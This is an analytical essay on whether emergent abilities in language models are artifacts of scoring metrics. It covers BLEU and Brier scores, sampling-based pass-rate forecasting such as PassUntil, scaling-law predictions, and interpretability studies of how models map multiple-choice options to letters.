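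Transliteration is a better test, because its answers have several words. But BLEU has a floor of its own. It takes the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the output that also occur in the reference, and combines them into a geometric mean. Suppose a model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others, and writes the right number of words. Ignoring accidental matches and the ends of sentences, the four shares are p, p², p³ and p⁴, so

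BLEU ≈ (p · p² · p³ · p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5

This gives a BLEU score of 0.3% at p = 0.1, 5% at p = 0.3 and 41% at p = 0.7, so a model could go from getting one word in ten right to three in ten with little visible change in its score on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about ROUGE-L-Sum, one of the scores in Wei and colleagues' graphs. Because it can combine partial matches with several reference answers, it favours models that make few mistakes, and in simulations it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

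The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words and should rise in proportion to p. Its jump on transliteration is therefore the best evidence in this set that something changed besides the scoring. But a word can span several tokens, especially in phonetic symbols. If a word has four tokens and the model gets each right half the time, it gets the whole word right only 6% of the time. A score based on single characters or sounds would have been more informative.

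### Counting metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results to test whether metrics create the apparent jumps in ability. They argued that abilities that really emerge should show a jump under every reasonable metric for the task, whereas jumps created by metrics should appear only under certain ones.

They searched for jumps with a formula from the original BIG-Bench study. Take a model family's scores in order of increasing scale, and call the change from each model to the next a step:

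emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a range of 40 and steps of 10, so the emergence score is 4. Scores of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 42 have a range of 41 and a median squared step of 1, so the emergence score is 41. The single large step doesn't affect the median, so one big jump among small changes produces a high score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which calls this measure breakthroughness, also gives a formula for steady improvement that uses the mean instead of the median. For the same two examples, that formula gives 4 and about 2.

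A high emergence score does not prove emergence. A model family with task scores of 1, 42, 41, 42 and 41 gets an emergence score of 41, although it improved early and then levelled off. Multiplying all the task scores by a constant does not change the emergence score, so a jump from 0.01% to 0.42% counts as much as one from 1% to 42%. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the formula could only suggest emergence, and checked the result against Wei's hand-made list.

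At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence according to the formula, and 4 did according to the hand labels. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labeled cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as evidence that emergence is a property of metrics rather than of combinations of tasks and models.

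The number of metrics is less informative than it sounds because, judging by their names, many of the 39 score only one task or a handful, such as "targets_reached" and "gender_minority_stereotype_score". A metric that scores a single task has only one chance to show a jump, and a measure of bias does not measure ability. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks are scored by exact match and multiple-choice grade, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not report. If that share were nine-tenths, the two metrics would account for about nine-tenths of the emergent tasks even if the choice of metric made no difference.

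They also warned that some jumps may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but their rough figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000. Even that total assumes every metric applies to every task. The warning is still reasonable for small tests like the one on logical arguments.

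Comparing several metrics on the same task and models avoids the problem of unequal use of metrics. In such comparisons, the jumps remained in Wei and colleagues' graphs of partial credit for three writing tasks but disappeared in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of multiple-choice tasks.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues chose tasks on which LaMDA had improved suddenly under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. If a model's probability for the correct option of a two-option question rises from 30% to 45%, its Brier score improves but its multiple-choice grade stays at 0. Under the Brier score, LaMDA improved gradually on these tasks.

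Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that part of this gradual improvement was not progress on the task. The ignorant model from the earlier example, which puts 99% on a randomly chosen option, has a Brier score of about 0.49. If it gives both options 50%, its Brier score falls to 0.25, but it is still guessing. Only a score below 0.25 shows that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

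The graph covers four tasks, with two, two, four and five options. Assuming that the published figures are averages over the options, Du and colleagues calculated that equal probabilities would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. By their reading, only the largest LaMDA did better than that. The smaller models' scores had been approaching those values as size increased, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that LaMDA's probabilities became less extreme with size. The Brier score therefore seems to have removed the jump from the graph without showing that the small models had part of the skill.

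The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The loss and the Brier score can improve while a model's outputs stay wrong or its choices stay random, and BLEU and ROUGE can stay near zero while individual tokens improve. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore transliteration or unscrambling, and Wei and colleagues' partial-credit scores were mostly too coarse to reveal gradual progress if there was any. The kink in the loss on transliteration remains the hardest result to attribute to the choice of metric, because Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth.

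Neither paper used small models to forecast when a large one would succeed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that these abilities are "still unpredictable" in the sense that the critique does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

### Right content in the wrong form

Learning the answer format could have contributed to both the scores and the losses. A model that identifies every sound in a phonetic sentence but writes the answer in the wrong script gets no credit for the words. A model that answers a sum with "The answer is 647" fails exact match. So does a model that gives the number and then writes another problem, unless software cuts off the reply after the number.

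The partial-credit graphs offer a rough check on whether added words made correct answers fail exact match. When the correct answer is 647, the reply "The answer is 647" scores 0.4 on the usual version of ROUGE-1, which balances completeness and brevity. If small models had often answered correctly in a short sentence, their ROUGE scores should have risen well before exact match did. They did not on modified arithmetic, so this explanation is unlikely for that task. Correct answers in long replies could still have gone undetected, because a correct number among 50 words scores only about 0.04.

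The early fall in the loss is easier to attribute to format. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4 on the first token of an answer. If it learns only that the answer begins with a digit, and spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, the loss drops to 2.3, although it still cannot add. The small LaMDA models may have been learning what answers look like while the larger ones learned to find them, which would produce a declining loss followed by an elbow. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, two solved examples may not have been enough to teach the smallest models the format. Wei lists the use of examples in word puzzles as a separate emergent ability, starting with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

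Results on another puzzle also hint that the set-up matters. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 solved 38.6% of puzzles in which the letters of a word had been rotated. Wei and colleagues listed a BIG-Bench task called "cycled letters" among those on which no model beat chance. The words may have differed in difficulty, but OpenAI also typically gave GPT-3 many more than two examples, and either difference could explain the gap.

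Neither Wei and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues measured how many BIG-Bench answers were in the required form, or how accurate those answers were. Without these measurements, they could not tell whether a model had learned to transliterate or only what a transliteration should look like. LaMDA's outputs are available through BIG-Bench, so other researchers could still count, at each model size, the replies in the wrong script, the replies with added words and the correct answers inside longer text.

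## Code generation, where small models' success rates are too low to see

Programming tests, like exact match, give no partial credit, although they accept any program that works. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. The model solves the problem only if its function passes all of several test cases.

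The form of the reply matters even more than in arithmetic, because the reply has to run as Python. A model asked for a function that finds the largest number in a list might write correct code but begin with "Here is the function", which is not valid Python, so the program never starts. Another model might use the right method but stop before the line that returns the answer, so every test fails.

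Some researchers add a partial-credit score. *SpecCoder* (2026) reports the average share of tests that each program passes, alongside the usual all-or-nothing pass rate. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026), which covers automatic rewriting of whole projects, also scores individual tests, because the usual measure counts a project that passes 99% of its tests as a failure. But the two faulty replies above would still score zero, and a function that always returns "true" might pass half the tests for a yes-or-no problem. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts how often the generated code loads and runs without an error, which is close to measuring f, the share of answers in the required form.

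### One sample per problem

If a small model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems and gets one attempt at each, the chance that it solves none is 0.9999^164, or 98.4%. In nearly all the remaining cases it solves exactly one and scores 0.6%, about 60 times its true rate. A model with ten times the success rate still scores zero 85% of the time, and one with a hundred times the rate does so 19% of the time. All three could appear as 0% on a graph.

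A researcher needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the weakest of these models. In the GPT-3 study, generating more sums was enough to reveal the small models' successes. New programming problems are harder to produce because each needs a description and a set of tests, so researchers usually sample more attempts at existing problems. For HumanEval, 30,000 attempts means about 183 per problem.

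*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes HumanEval as relatively easy by 2025 standards, but harder tests have the same problem. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave 15 recent models five attempts at each of 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method of simulating physical systems. On one task, only 4 of the 75 attempts succeeded, two by Claude Fable 5.1 and two by Gemini 4 Argon. The other 13 models scored zero, but a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

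### Sampling until a program passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a method called PassUntil, which keeps sampling until the model succeeds. The model writes a program, software tests it immediately, and the process repeats until r programs have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

pass rate ≈ r/K

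A model that first succeeds on attempt 8,000 therefore gets an estimated success rate of 1/8,000, or 0.0125%. Easy problems need few attempts, which leaves more computing time for hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and limited attempts to 10,000 on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.

The ratio r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it is too high on average because an early lucky success produces a large overestimate. With a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7% when r = 1 and about 1.9% when r = 2. This may not have affected the HumanEval results much. The paper's appendix lists pass rates for two of the problems, and one of those rates is 0.796875, which cannot equal 1/K or 2/K for any whole number K. All the listed rates are multiples of 1/1,600, so the researchers apparently drew a fixed 1,600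 samples for each of these problems.

At very low pass rates, some successes are luck. Hu and colleagues also tested models on Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task in which the model names a film from a row of emojis. They accepted any output that contained the title, so a model could pass by accident if the title was a common word such as "It". Large and small models passed these questions about equally often, so Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the task's 50 questions. A wrong program can also pass if the tests are weak, so a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 is not always evidence of a little skill.

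### The scaling law and its forecast

Hu and colleagues derived a scaling law for the pass rate from the same reasoning that gave p^L for arithmetic. For a model with N parameters,

pass rate = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. The derivation assumes that the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate, and that one correct solution is much more probable than the others. Under this law, −ln(pass rate) shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in size, just as the loss did in the invented arithmetic example. On a graph of ln(−ln(pass rate)) against ln N, the law is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

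To test it, the researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series to predict the largest model's pass rate, both averaged over all questions and for each question separately.

| Test and training data | Measured | Forecast from averages | Forecast from single questions |
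|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the forecast for HumanEval with code-only training, which missed by 0.05% of the measured value. Some of that precision must be luck, because even with 1,600 samples per problem, random variation would typically shift the measured rate by about half a percent of its value. The other forecasts from single questions missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, which is still good for pass rates this low. But the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the next one down, so the results are little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be over larger increases in compute.

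Fitting each question separately helped on three of the four tests, because questions differ greatly in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest code-only model to 80% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. On another, it was zero in the three smallest models and 0.8% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so an average over the two problems mostly reflects the easier one.

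For problems with too few successes to fit, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference solution. They used easier problems to learn how loss relates to pass rate, predicted the large model's loss on the hard problems, and converted that loss to a pass rate. They stressed that loss could not have replaced sampling, because learning the conversion requires measuring some pass rates first.

### Tasks on which improvement accelerated

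PassUntil did not make every ability predictable. Hu and colleagues also used it on eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the pass rate improved faster at larger sizes than the scaling law allows, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. Each test had only 20 questions, so the shapes of the pass-rate curves are uncertain. Several of the tasks also require little more than copying an unfamiliar format, so the acceleration may come from learning the format rather than from reasoning.

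Hu and colleagues proved that the number of steps in a task, a common explanation for emergence, cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows their law. Steps that improve quickly soon contribute little to −ln(pass rate), so its decline slows to the pace of the slowest-improving step.

They suggested instead that a network contains several mechanisms (circuits) for the same task. A slowly improving one may work better in small models, until a faster one overtakes it. An invented example has two such mechanisms, and the model's pass rate is that of the better one:

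| Model size | −ln(pass rate), slow mechanism | −ln(pass rate), fast mechanism | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 | 16 | 0.03% |
| 10× | 7 | 8 | 0.09% |
| 100× | 6.1 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000× | 5.4 | 2 | 13.5% |

Extending the trend from the two smallest models predicts a pass rate of 0.5% for the largest, which actually reaches 13.5%. More samples would not improve this forecast, because the small models' pass rates show no effect of the faster mechanism. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the accelerating tasks better than the scaling law did, but it is also more flexible. Hu and colleagues did not look for the mechanisms inside their models, and they called their test of the idea superficial.

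### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had already made a much longer-range forecast. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. With C for training compute, the formula was

−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

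For a single problem, this has the same form as Hu and colleagues' law. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI did not give the size of the errors.

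This is impressive over a thousandfold gap in compute, but it is not a forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score, which was 67%, because the average of the logarithms does not determine the average pass rate. Pass rates of 1% and 81% on two problems have the same average logarithm as 9% on both, but the average pass rates are 41% and 9%. OpenAI also needed problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough samples. The 15 problems it left out, 9% of the test, are the ones where an ability would be most likely to appear without warning.

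### Forecasts since then

Later work has made forecasts of this kind easier to check. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, researchers at Apple fitted the same kind of curve directly to benchmark scores, using training compute instead of model size. They predicted HumanEval pass rates for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. However, they used only models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so their method can't be applied until models already show measurable ability.

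The same researchers compared their method with two-stage forecasts, which first predict a continuous measure from compute and then convert it into a score. Across their tests, the two-stage forecasts were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, and their direct forecasts by 1.5. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such forecasts work, using mathematics problems instead of code and Pythia, a public model family with up to 12 billion parameters. Forecasts from compute were reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. At that distance, the forecast of −ln(pass rate) was off by about 10%. A formula based on the probability of a reference solution had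 much more stable constants, which barely changed when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. However, its forecasts were about as accurate as the others, and it only converts that probability into a pass rate, so the probability must still be predicted for a model that does not exist yet.

The fitted curves also apply only to one way of training. Pythia's curve for a single attempt at GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, levels off at around 14% as compute increases. GPT-4, whose training data included some of GSM8K's practice problems, scored 92%.

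### Forecasting from expert solutions and from loss

In 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* introduced more elaborate proxies, measures that stand in for the score. They are based on the idea that a model which cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step. The researchers run the model on a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. From the model's next-token probabilities they calculate ten statistics, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five choices. They average each statistic in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare tokens, which gives 80 proxies.

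For each test, the researchers picked a proxy by checking how well its early values predicted slightly later ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, their forecasts reached 18 times further into training and missed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Forecasts from overall loss missed by an average of 5.9 points, and those from the amount of training by 5.5. The proxy forecast was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from the amount of training was almost exactly right.

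All ten were multiple-choice tests, whose accuracy is hard to predict for separate reasons, and none involved writing code. On harder tests, including a set of competitive programming problems, the researchers forecast the proxy over a fourfold increase in training, with an error of about 3% of the proxy's range, but they did not forecast the scores. Combinations of proxies ranked 18 existing models well on the programming problems, but ranking models is easier than predicting when one will start to succeed.

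Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used a simpler proxy, the loss on pretraining text. They fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws at 268 million. The forecast was accurate when they searched 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for each model size, but no trend was visible when they searched only 4 or 16.

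Longer forecasts of the loss failed even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent sets of 128 training runs. The resulting curves agreed near the data but then drifted apart, mainly because each gave a different estimate of the level at which the loss would stop falling. These estimates can change the choice between two network designs. In their comparison, one design eventually won when they estimated the level separately for each, but the other stayed ahead when they assumed the same level for both.

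They did not try to predict benchmark scores, and they cite their earlier work, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They argue for using loss because models with equal loss have similar abilities, whatever those abilities are. This is enough for choosing between two designs, but it holds only if the training data stay the same.

### From a smooth proxy to a pass rate

Forecasters could manage a steep link between proxy and score if they knew its shape. Under Hu and colleagues' law, the pass rate is exp(−x), where x falls smoothly as model size grows. If a forecast of x is 10% too low, about the error that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found, a true pass rate of 0.01% becomes a forecast of 0.025%, and 37% becomes 41%. The forecast for the weak model is 2.5 times too high, which could matter if the task is dangerous and people can attempt it thousands of times, but both errors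 are tolerable for most other purposes.

The bigger difficulty is that small models' results may not show how loss relates to pass rate at all. If their losses on the reference solutions range from 2.0 to 1.2 and none of them ever solves a problem, a forecaster may confidently predict that the next model's loss will reach 1.0. But the forecaster can't tell whether that model will solve anything, because the results are equally consistent with a first success at a loss of 1.1 or 0.6. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) contains a real example of how a smooth measure can make forecasting look easier than it is. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, replacing the pass rate with the loss per byte of the reference answer cut the forecast error for a 13-billion-parameter model from 23.6% to 1.0%. The smaller error, however, is apparently for predicting that loss,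 not the pass rate.

Proxies based on reference solutions also don't measure how a model formats its own answers. A model can assign high probability to each line of a reference solution and still begin its own answer with a sentence of English. Its pass rate would then stay at zero while the proxy improved, and could jump after a little training on the format.

Sampling and proxies therefore work best together. Sampling small models heavily, or fine-tuning them on the task, can show where success begins, and a proxy can extend the trend. This seems a reasonable way to predict the success rate of a model trained in the same way with perhaps ten times the compute. It is much less reliable if the larger model uses a mechanism that the small models do not yet use.

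A change in training can also break the link between loss and coding performance. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several symbols at once often write better code than ordinary models but have a worse loss per byte. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores on a combined index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which a curve fitted to base models would not have predicted. Leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time.

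## Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions: naming the letter or knowing the answer

To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model must work out which option is right and then name the letter beside it. Researchers can remove the second step by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each option. If a model scores higher this way than by letter, it can identify some right answers that it can't give as letters.

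Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) scored three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla both ways on MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text | Text minus letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% | 2 points |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% | 6 points |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% | −3 points |

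The scores apparently cover all 57 subjects, since Lieberum and colleagues describe the test as the standard version. Only their study of how the model works inside used a subset of six subjects, on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

The letter scores have the usual shape of an emergent ability, with two model sizes at chance and a third far above it. The text scores start to rise at a smaller model size. With about 16,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points, so the 6-point gap at 7 billion parameters is too large to be sampling error.

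From 7 to 70 billion parameters, however, the text score rises by 33 points, compared with 42 for the letter score. The 9-point difference arises because the smaller model scores 6 points lower with letters than with text, while the larger one scores 3 points higher. The answer format therefore explains why the letter curve was flat up to 7 billion parameters, but only about a fifth of its rise after that.

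Correcting for guessing makes the change in knowledge clearer. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k)/4

The text scores imply that k is about 3% at 1 billion parameters, 9% at 7 billion and 53% at 70 billion. The text curve is also steep. Extending a straight line through the first two text scores, on a logarithmic scale of model size, would have predicted about 38% for the largest model, which scored 65%. The smaller models' text scores would have given some sign of the improvement, but not a good forecast of it. As with GPT-3, the gap between the two largest sizes is too wide to show how sudden the rise was.

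The 6-point figure is also less certain than the 33-point one, because Lieberum and colleagues don't explain how they scored the text, and the scoring method can change the result a great deal. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate found in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) that GPT-3's text score on the science questions of OpenBookQA ranged from 35% to 57%, depending on the adjustment for each option's length and commonness. A different adjustment could have moved Chinchilla's 32% by several points in either direction.

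### A test that needs no knowledge

To check that the smaller models' trouble was with naming the letter, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that required no factual knowledge. Each question gives a token, such as a word fragment, and four lettered options, one of which is the same token. The model has to give the matching option's letter. Only the 70-billion-parameter version did better than chance.

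The smaller versions' average loss on the correct letter was ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as that of a model that splits all its probability evenly among A, B, C and D. So they had learned that the answer should be one of these four letters, but not which one was correct. In terms of the earlier formula, f was close to 1 and *a* was at chance.

This result counts against the view that flat curves come from harsh scoring. Cross-entropy loss, a continuous metric, would have dropped below 1.39 if the smaller models had given the right letter even slightly more probability without being overconfident. It did not improve between 1 and 7 billion parameters. On MMLU as a whole, the letter score missed some of the models' knowledge, but the smaller models do seem to have been unable to find the right letter.

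### Shuffling the options

Robinson and colleagues named this skill symbol binding. It means connecting an option's content to its symbol. They tested it by changing the order of the options. In one example, GPT-3 chose A when A was pizza, and chose A again when they reversed the list and A became French beans.

Four options can appear in 24 orders. Robinson and colleagues gave the model every order and recorded which option it chose by content, whatever the letter. Their measure is

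agreement = orders in which the model picks its most common choice / all orders

A model that picks pizza in 18 of the 24 orders scores 75%. One that always says A scores 25%, because each option is first in a quarter of the orders. That is the lowest possible score, although Robinson and colleagues call it the random baseline. A model that picked a letter at random each time would score about 35%, because by chance it would pick one option more often than the others. The measure is useful for separating symbol binding from knowledge because it ignores whether the answer is right. For example, a model that always preferred the longest option could score 100%.

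The test used 100 OpenBookQA questions. The largest InstructGPT and Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code, were highly consistent. GPT-3 did about half as well, and the much smaller GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Solved examples in the prompt made all the models more consistent.

InstructGPT and Codex both started from GPT-3's parameters, so comparing them with GPT-3 holds model size constant. The text scores below come from the best of three scoring methods. RACE-m is a reading comprehension test.

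| Model | OpenBookQA, text | OpenBookQA, letter | RACE-m, text | RACE-m, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 89.6% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% | 67.0% | 89.2% |

On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT's letter score was 36 points higher than GPT-3's, while its text score was only 1 point higher. The gain in letter score is nearly as large as Chinchilla's jump on MMLU, but it came with no increase in model size and little sign of new knowledge.

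The same table shows that text scores can also understate a model's ability. InstructGPT scored 19 points higher on letters than on text. When a model is scored by text, the prompt may not list the options together, and the model can assign a correct answer a low probability because it is awkwardly worded. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version may likewise have been more capable than its 32% text score suggests, in which case its letter score understated its ability by more than 6 points.

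Codex's result also suggests that symbol binding may come from training on code. Codex's extra training consisted entirely of Python files, and Robinson and colleagues point out that predicting code requires keeping track of which name or position stands for which item. But CodeParrot, a GPT-2 model trained on code, was no more consistent than GPT-2. The smaller InstructGPT they tested also stayed near 25%. Size seems to have mattered too, although the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 was less consistent than GPT-3.

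### Twenty-six small models

By the end of 2023, many people were running small open models on their own computers, and multiple-choice tests were the usual way to rank them. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested whether 26 of these models, with 1.3 to 7.1 billion parameters, could handle the format at all. The questions asked, in five different wordings, whether each of 885 statements was true, and the options were always "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" and "Prefer not to answer". Base models also got eight solved examples.

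Khatun and Brown concluded that 17 of the 26 models (65%) did not understand the task, because the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token added up to about zero. Comparing the four letters for these models meant comparing tiny numbers. Of the 17, 15 chose the same letter for almost every statement.

This failure is more basic than that of Chinchilla's smaller versions, which gave nearly all their probability to the four letters. The usual MMLU scoring method would treat both alike.

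But the zero totals may exaggerate the problem. Zephyr 7B was one of the 17, yet it gave varied answers and kept to them when Khatun and Brown shuffled the options. It may have put its probability on a different token for the same letter. Many vocabularies have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, and a model can treat them as unrelated. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this problem by ending their prompts with an opening bracket, so that only the plain letter could follow.

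The models' written replies, which are better evidence, were also poor. Half the models answered "A" to most or all questions, and another six mostly gave no usable answer. Some listed all the options without choosing, and base models often went on to write more questions. Shuffling the options showed that 11 of the 13 models that favoured "A" were choosing the letter rather than the word "Yes". Only two models, both versions of Mistral 7B, passed all the checks.

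Size can't explain most of these differences, since 22 of the 26 models had between 5.8 and 7.1 billion parameters. Falcon 7B failed every check that Mistral 7B passed. The smallest model, an instruction-tuned version of OPT, put its probability on the four letters but nearly always chose A.

### How a model finds the letter

Lieberum and colleagues studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the right letter. Each of the model's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Using a method called activation patching, the researchers ran the model on two questions with different correct letters, copied a component's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed.

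In Chinchilla, 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, together accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Copying all 45 at once carried over most of the model's accuracy.

Two kinds of attention head are mainly responsible for selecting the letter. Heads that the researchers call content gatherers attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct option and bring information about it forward. "Correct letter" heads in later layers use this information to find that option's label and raise the probability of its letter. The model needs this indirect route because it processes the prompt from left to right. The label B comes before the text of option B, so nothing stored at the label's position can show whether B is correct.

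The correct letter heads appear to identify an answer by something like its position in the list, such as "the second item". Lieberum and colleagues compressed the signals these heads use to match an answer to its label into three dimensions, and the heads worked just as well. The four labels then sat roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, since four points need at least three dimensions to all be equally far apart. But the mechanism was partly specific to A, B, C and D. With random capital letters as labels, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the effect, and with the numbers 1 to 4 the model itself did badly.

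The test that needs no knowledge involved largely the same components. This makes it more likely that the 7-billion-parameter version failed both tests for the same reason, although Lieberum and colleagues did not trace that version's components.

A later paper, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), studied open models from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families and found similar heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with 32 layers, the information that decides the letter entered mainly at layer 24, through a single attention head, and later layers raised the letter's probability. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the network at first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the given labels only at layer 29.

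In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) asked when a model selects an option and when it selects a letter. They gave science questions to a 3-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal state. Right after the last option, a probe could already identify the winning one.

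Wong and colleagues then scrambled the labels while leaving the options in place. The same probe could still predict the position of the winning option, but no longer its letter. The letter became readable only near the end of the prompt. They conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and then look up its letter.

The first stage of this account has weaker support than the second. Editing the signal right after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, while editing it at the final opening bracket had a large effect. A probe can find information that the model does not use in that form. The stages also overlap. In Llama, copying a signal of correctness between prompts restored 87% of the original preference when the researchers matched options by letter and none when they matched them by text, so some information about the letter is already present while the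 model reads the options.

Still, two stages would explain how a model can score 32% by text and 26% by letter. The model would sometimes choose the right option but fail to find its letter.

### Answers that never reach the output

If a model chooses an option before it identifies the letter, researchers should be able to read the choice directly. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, did this with single attention heads. For each option, they measured how closely the head's query at the end of the prompt matched its key at the end of that option's line, and they took the option with the closest match as the answer. They used 5% of each test to find the best head and the rest to measure its accuracy.

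In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, with no solved examples, the head scored 63% on MMLU, compared with 59% for the model's own letters. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, the head scored 63% and the model's letters 39%. The model does depend on heads of this kind, since disabling all of them lowered its accuracy to nearly chance.

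Simple methods that didn't require looking inside the network recovered much of the hidden accuracy on HellaSwag. Correcting for the model's preference for certain letters also raised the score to 63%, and adding one solved example to the prompt raised it to 61%. This suggests that the model had the necessary skill but did not apply it reliably when the prompt was unfamiliar.

Large models can also give the wrong letter when one of their attention heads selects the right option. On a set of dialogues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose the right letter only 19% of the time, while its best attention head selected the right option 69% of the time. Part of this gap may have another explanation, because Tulchinskii and colleagues added "None of the above" and "I don't know" to every question, and these were always wrong. A model that often chose "I don't know" would score badly even if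 it could match letters to options perfectly.

### Size or practice

Finding an option in a list and copying its label seems too simple to require a model with 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues say in a footnote that the skill probably appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is inherently hard for a neural network to learn. They did not test this, but later results mostly support it.

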